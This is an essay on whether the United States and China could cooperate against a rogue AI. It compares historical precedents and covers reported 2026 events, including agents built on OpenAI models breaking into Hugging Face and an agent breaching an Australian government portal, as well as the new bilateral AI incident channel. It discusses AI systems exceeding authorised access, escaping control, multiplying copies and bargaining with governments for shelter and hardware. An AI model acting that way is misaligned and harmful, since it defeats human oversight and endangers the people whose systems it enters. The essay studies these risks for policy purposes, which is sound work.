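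Getting rivals to the table is a modest aim, since Britain, France and the Soviet Union negotiated through the summer of 1939 without forming an alliance. Greminger's precedents also differ in how much countries had to give up. The superpowers could stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while keeping their own, but cutting carbon emissions was expensive, and global emissions kept rising for decades after the first climate treaty. The cybercrime convention is aimed at criminals. For governments' own conduct in cyberspace, UN expert groups have recommended only confidence-building measures and non-binding limits, according to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*.

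The table compares a rogue AI with the four main threats from the earlier sections. The entries for a rogue AI are guesses, because no system has yet acted on a large scale in the way the definition describes.

| | Nazi Germany | Smallpox | Jihadist groups | COVID-19 | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it start inside one of the rivals? | No | Through a laboratory leak | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
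| Could it offer one rival a deal? | Yes | No | To some governments | No | Possibly |
| Was it hard to detect or attribute? | No | Rarely | Often | For several weeks, and its origin is still disputed | Possibly |
| How long did governments have to organise? | Years | Decades | Years, but only days or weeks for a single plot | Weeks | Perhaps days |
| Did a rival want the thing itself? | No | Yes, as a weapon | Sometimes, as proxies | No | Yes, as a technology |

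### When the danger starts in a rival's laboratory

A rogue AI would probably come from an American or Chinese developer. That country's government might keep quiet because it feared blame or demands to shut down its other AI systems, or because it hoped to solve the problem before anyone noticed. The Soviet government contained the Aralsk outbreak of 1971 without telling the WHO, and China held back the coronavirus genome in January 2020 even though its own people were the most exposed.

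A government could sometimes deal with a rogue AI alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how an AI company could restrict or cut off access to the model causing the harm, while computing providers suspend the hardware it needs to spread. Neither step requires help from a rival. But if a government tries this, fails, and only then warns other countries, they will have lost time they needed to prepare.

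*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that, if an American-led project paused its most advanced training because a catastrophe seemed imminent, the United States should tell China about the pause, ideally with evidence that China could verify, and begin working towards a non-proliferation treaty. China might still suspect a trick to slow it down, much as Stalin suspected Churchill's motives in 1941. The most convincing evidence might also show China how to build a similar system.

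The best argument for openness is that the country of origin would have the most useful information, such as how the system was built and what it did before it escaped. Other governments would therefore benefit from rewarding honesty, even if they were furious about the accident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that companies review incidents without assigning blame, so that the people closest to an incident will say what happened. Governments could make each other a similar promise, but they would struggle to keep it if many of their citizens had died.

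### A separate deal with the AI

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, describes American officials planning for a rogue AI. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that it might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Nobody is sure how to prevent this, so the officials settle for an emergency shutdown system at data centres.

A deal between a government and a rogue AI could look a little like Stalin's pact with Hitler in 1939. The government might receive stolen secrets or weapons research in return for sheltering the AI and supplying it with electricity and computer chips. Unlike Hitler, who could promise eastern Poland to only one side, an AI running as many copies could offer the same research to the American and Chinese governments on the same day. Each might accept because it feared that the other already had.

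Governments have a good reason to refuse a deal with a rogue AI. Hitler broke his pact with Stalin after 22 months, and Stalin had spent much of that time helping to supply him. A government that gave a rogue AI more hardware would strengthen a partner whose promises it couldn't enforce. A desperate government might take that risk anyway, as the Tlaxcalans did when they allied with Cortés.

Rivals could also follow the Allied example and announce beforehand that neither would bargain with a rogue AI or shelter a copy of it. But each would find it hard to check whether the other was keeping that promise. In 1945 Stalin suspected a secret deal even though the western Allies had told him about their talks with a German general. Talks with an AI system would leave much less for a rival's spies to see.

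### Who is attacking?

The RAND scenario opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, amid reports of similar attacks worldwide. According to Smith and colleagues, participants said an attack from China would be an act of war, and that they would need to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult.

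Participants played only American officials, so the two-hour exercises provide no evidence about how Beijing would react. The organisers revealed the culprit after one week of game time, but a real investigation could take much longer. Participants did identify steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These would give investigators more time before the government had to decide whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner.

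The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted by The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A denial would prove little, because a guilty government would deny it too.

Evidence that is risky to fake would be more persuasive. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance China ordered an attack. They believe an innocent China would hand over the AI system's records 80% of the time, and a guilty one only 20%. If China hands them over, the chance it is guilty falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 20%.

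Rivals have sometimes avoided a war with only a doubtful denial to rely on. In 2018, American aircraft bombed a force in eastern Syria that included Russian mercenaries. Russian officers had disowned the force, and Moscow did not retaliate. The denial was enough because both governments wanted to avoid a war. It might not have been enough if the force had killed American civilians at home.

### Days instead of months

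Britain and the Soviet Union signed their agreement three weeks after the German invasion, and it took them and the United States more than three months to agree on supplies. They had this much time because the German army had hundreds of miles to cross. A computer program could spread much faster. If a rogue AI doubled its number of copies every day, one copy would become about two million in three weeks. A large system would probably run short of suitable computers well before then, so cutting off its access to hardware early could make a great difference.

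Governments can partly solve this problem by making arrangements in advance. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted a detailed response plan and felt that the United States had not done the necessary thinking. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests preparing for AI crises in as much detail as the United States once planned for nuclear war. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need it. COVAX supports this advice, because it had to organise itself during the pandemic.

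Regular talks still fall far short of a joint plan. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the new American-Chinese channel for AI incidents with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, and notes that the channel has no enforcement or verification. An official could use it to report an escaped AI, but somebody would still need the authority to switch off a data centre.

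Smaller incidents could give the two governments some practice at working together. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as advanced AI and autonomous agents become part of complex economic, technical and social systems. Officials who had handled several together would know whom to call and what to ask. But if one side hid an incident and the other found out, the next warning might be harder to believe.

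### The technology as the prize

The Allies wanted to destroy Nazi Germany, whereas the United States and China both want more powerful AI. War on the Rocks reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, a leading American AI company, calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI could soon alter the balance of power among nations. OpenAI has suggested that the closest historical parallel may be the first years of the Cold War, when the wartime alliance had already broken down.

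*US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, in China's Global Times, criticises Washington for treating any narrowing of its AI lead as a threat, which leaves little room for cooperation. It points out that the danger doesn't depend on which country's company made a model, and cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. It proposes that the two countries cooperate on reporting incidents and testing AI agents for unauthorised actions.

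Smallpox is the nearest precedent. The Soviet weapons programme did not stop the eradication campaign, partly because the military could keep the virus in storage. A government that fought one escaped AI while training a stronger one would take a greater risk, because the new one might escape too.

Competition could also make it harder to eliminate every copy of the rogue AI. Participants in the RAND exercise thought it would be valuable to capture copies and study them. If the system was more capable than anything either country had built, each might want to keep a copy and doubt the other's promise to delete its own. Similarly, the United States and Russia still hold smallpox virus nearly half a century after the last known case.

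States have sometimes let a rival catch up or overtake them without a fight. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to stop it from building an atomic bomb, and Britain gave way to American leadership during the twentieth century. These cases suggest that a government might pause its own AI work in an emergency even if the pause helped its rival. But the United States still had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union in 1949, and the British regarded the United States as a friend.

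Other governments have used force or sabotage to keep an enemy from getting nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States and Israel are widely believed to have used a computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* advises Washington to prepare for threats of military action, even nuclear strikes, if a nuclear-armed adversary is convinced that an American project is close to a decisive advantage.

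The rivalry would matter less if the joint effort had a narrow aim. Deleting one escaped system would not require either government to stop its own research, as MIRI's halt would. In the hypothetical attack described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments go further after the first success. They treat the attack as a warning of worse to come and agree to measures such as limiting the size of new training runs.

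The historical evidence for that second step is mixed. The wartime allies stopped making sacrifices for each other soon after beating Germany. After the laboratory leak in Birmingham, however, countries gave up their smallpox samples until only two official stocks remained. Most had no military or commercial use for the virus, so giving it up was much easier than giving up powerful AI would be.

### Opening networks to a rival

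To trace an AI across borders, investigators might need to know which computers it had entered and which security flaws it had used, information that would also help a rival's hackers. Bucknall and colleagues examine a milder version of this problem, in which rivals do AI safety research together. Before comparing four areas of work, they warn that such research could help the rival, expose secrets, or make AI systems more powerful everywhere.

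| Area | Example of joint work | A danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | A partner might insert a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it | A country might promote standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for research | A partner might misuse the computers or plant a backdoor |
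| Evaluations | Testing what AI systems can do | Methods for getting a system's best performance could also help a rival improve its own |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification can be limited to confirming what a country has already claimed, and protocols mostly record what both sides know. Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks, not the benefits, so a riskier area might still be more worthwhile. Cooperating in an emergency could also require more openness than cooperating on research. They note that estimating the threat AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may take detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which many governments would refuse to give a rival.

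The wartime allies faced a similar difficulty at Poltava, where the Soviets insisted on guarding the American bombers themselves and failed to protect them. Even careful exchanges can become politically impossible. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together in the 1990s on protecting nuclear materials, sharing general techniques but not weapon designs. The programme ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

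Much of the work against a rogue AI might not require foreign access, though. Each country could search its own networks and send the other a description of the malicious code without revealing which computers contained it, much as American agencies leave their sources out of terrorism warnings. ITIF, a Washington think tank, says the two countries can report incidents and test systems together without shared laws. Each government would still need to believe that the other had finished searching, because a copy that survived in one country could spread again. The verification methods that Bucknall and colleagues favour might help, but only if researchers had developed them before the crisis.

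### What would make cooperation easier?

Some features of a rogue AI favour cooperation. The first is that rivals can warn each other about it without giving up much. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). American and Russian intelligence services have kept sending each other terrorism warnings even when relations between their countries were much worse than those between the US and China.

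Most of those warnings concerned attackers the sender had not helped create. A government that reported an escape from one of its own laboratories would be admitting a failure, which gives it a reason to stay silent. The channel may therefore work best for systems that a criminal group or a third country has lost control of. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who also value the talks for the insight they give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to keep talking, but China also has a reason to say less.

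A rogue AI that threatened every country would also leave fewer of them able to stay out of the fight. In 2021 rich countries could keep their vaccines for themselves and hope that no dangerous variant would arrive from abroad. The United States and China use much of the same software and depend on the same international trade, so neither could easily ignore an AI that was spreading through the other's networks. This would give them a reason to cooperate only while the AI threatened both at once. An AI that could choose its targets might leave one country alone for as long as that was useful, as the Houthis reportedly promised to do for Chinese and Russian ships.

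## What have the United States and China done about AI incidents so far?

Several times in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) entered outside computer systems without permission while companies were testing or training them. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government. As far as the public knows, no agent permanently escaped its developers, so these incidents were much less serious than a rogue AI would be. They still gave the United States and China a reason to decide how they would warn each other about a more serious one.

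### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Chow reports that they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, while The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that they discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. The meeting came two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it can't have been prompted by it. Officials in both countries were already worried about Mythos, a model Anthropic released in April that proved unusually good at cyberattacks.

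Relations over AI were poor that summer. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

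Less than two weeks later, on 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. This probably made it easier for Beijing to accept, because China could discuss incidents without first arguing about chips.

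Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

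The two governments used different words for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, and named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt it, Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. The disagreement matters little in practice, because the Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general. But the White House had announced an agreement on the term that Beijing would not confirm, which is a reason to be careful with later American accounts of what Xi accepted.

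Bessent described the plans more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

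Six days later the Trump administration announced new chip restrictions. The United States already limited direct sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the new rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on these chips from data centres in other countries. On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen anyway on 19 November, for about an hour. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and said the technology must remain under human control. The account did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

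### The understanding on military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

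China's public call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House wrote in its summary of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go further by covering all major military operations, but nobody has said which operations are major. It is also unclear whether an officer who approves a computer's recommendation after a few seconds has taken part in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

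The table separates what both governments have announced from what is known only from American officials.

| | Announced by both | Reported only by the American side | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | The two sides expect to exchange methods for testing models | How much technical detail they will share |
| Incident channel | They will set one up | It will carry direct alerts about serious incidents | Which incidents count, who receives the alert and what the sender must disclose |
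| Military decisions | Nothing specific | Humans must take part, and AI must not carry out major actions alone | What "major" and "take part" mean |

The channel may be less developed than even the first column suggests. In late November, The Straits Times described it only as an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two countries to notify each other.

### Which incidents would count?

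In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody knows which incidents would justify using it. The Cold War agreements were more specific. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.

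Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for AI. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

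The choice of threshold would have mattered in 2026. Under Triolo's, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the July intrusion at Hugging Face, because the company is based in the United States. Under Chan's, it probably would not have had to, because nobody has reported harm on the scale of a hospital closing. The breach in Australia might not have met either threshold, although an agent that can get into an Australian government system could presumably get into a Chinese one.

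A low threshold would produce many notices about minor events, and officials might stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, the first notice might come only after an AI had done serious damage. A low threshold seems better at the start, if only because it would give officials practice in handling notices.

### The five questions in 2026

Both governments say people must stay in control of AI, but it isn't clear that they see the same threat. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. By November, Trump was more open to rules. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent*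 (Frudd, 2026). He has also said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

American officials often treat China as the main source of danger. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face used an American company's models. A government that expects trouble mainly from abroad may be slow to notice it at home, and even slower to report it to the country it has been blaming. Bessent came closest to describing a rogue AI as a shared problem when he said later talks could cover responses to autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

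So far, cooperation has required little of either side. Neither has offered to slow its own AI work, and NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." A promise to set up a channel isn't yet joint action. Sending a detailed notice could be riskier, because it might reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit.

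Checking is the weakest part of the arrangement, because each government may not know what its own companies are doing. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more power over its companies and recently introduced rules on safety testing and loss of control, but it divides the work among several ministries and regulators and has no central body for AI safety.

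Better reporting inside each country would make its silence more reassuring to the other. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that American officials think there is a 40% chance that a Chinese laboratory will have a serious incident in a given year. If the laboratory tells its government half the time, and the government passes on half of what it hears, Washington learns of a quarter of such incidents. After a year without a notice, the chance that an incident had happened would be (0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6), or 33%, not much lower than the original 40%. If each step worked 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 11%. Triolo also thinks that both governments need to require such reports before they can agree on when to notify each other.

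No AI system has been able to offer either country a separate deal. A more immediate risk is that one government will use an incident against the other. If China reported that one of its models had behaved dangerously, members of Congress could cite the report as a reason to restrict chip sales further. Beijing might expect this and not report the incident.

The talks also have no agreed end point. This matters less for a warning channel than for a war, because both sides can keep a channel open indefinitely with little effort. But the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new dispute over tariffs or chips could easily disrupt the AI talks.

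### Can the channel survive a crisis?

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, doubts that cooperation will go much further. He said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can support. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Still, he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

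Triolo is more hopeful about the channel. He thinks it could remain useful when tensions rise, provided both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. American and Russian warnings about terrorists continued despite the war in Ukraine, which gives his view some support. But a government that is angry or embarrassed may not answer, even when a line exists. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

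McGuire and Triolo could both be right, because McGuire is mainly asking how far cooperation will go, while Triolo is asking whether a narrow form of it can last. The events of November fit both views. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the two leaders still met and talked about AI safety. However, the chip rules were new, and China had not yet carried out its threat to retaliate.

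The arrangement also depends heavily on two people. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that success would depend on turning the leaders' agreements into working arrangements, so that presidents don't have to step into every dispute. The smallpox campaign benefited from this kind of delegation. For an AI channel, delegation would mean naming the offices that send and receive alerts and giving them technical staff.

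Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A list of contacts and a written definition of a serious incident would be modest results from that meeting but would settle much of what the September agreement left open. Outsiders may find it hard to learn whether anyone has used the channel, because either government could have good reasons to keep an alert secret.
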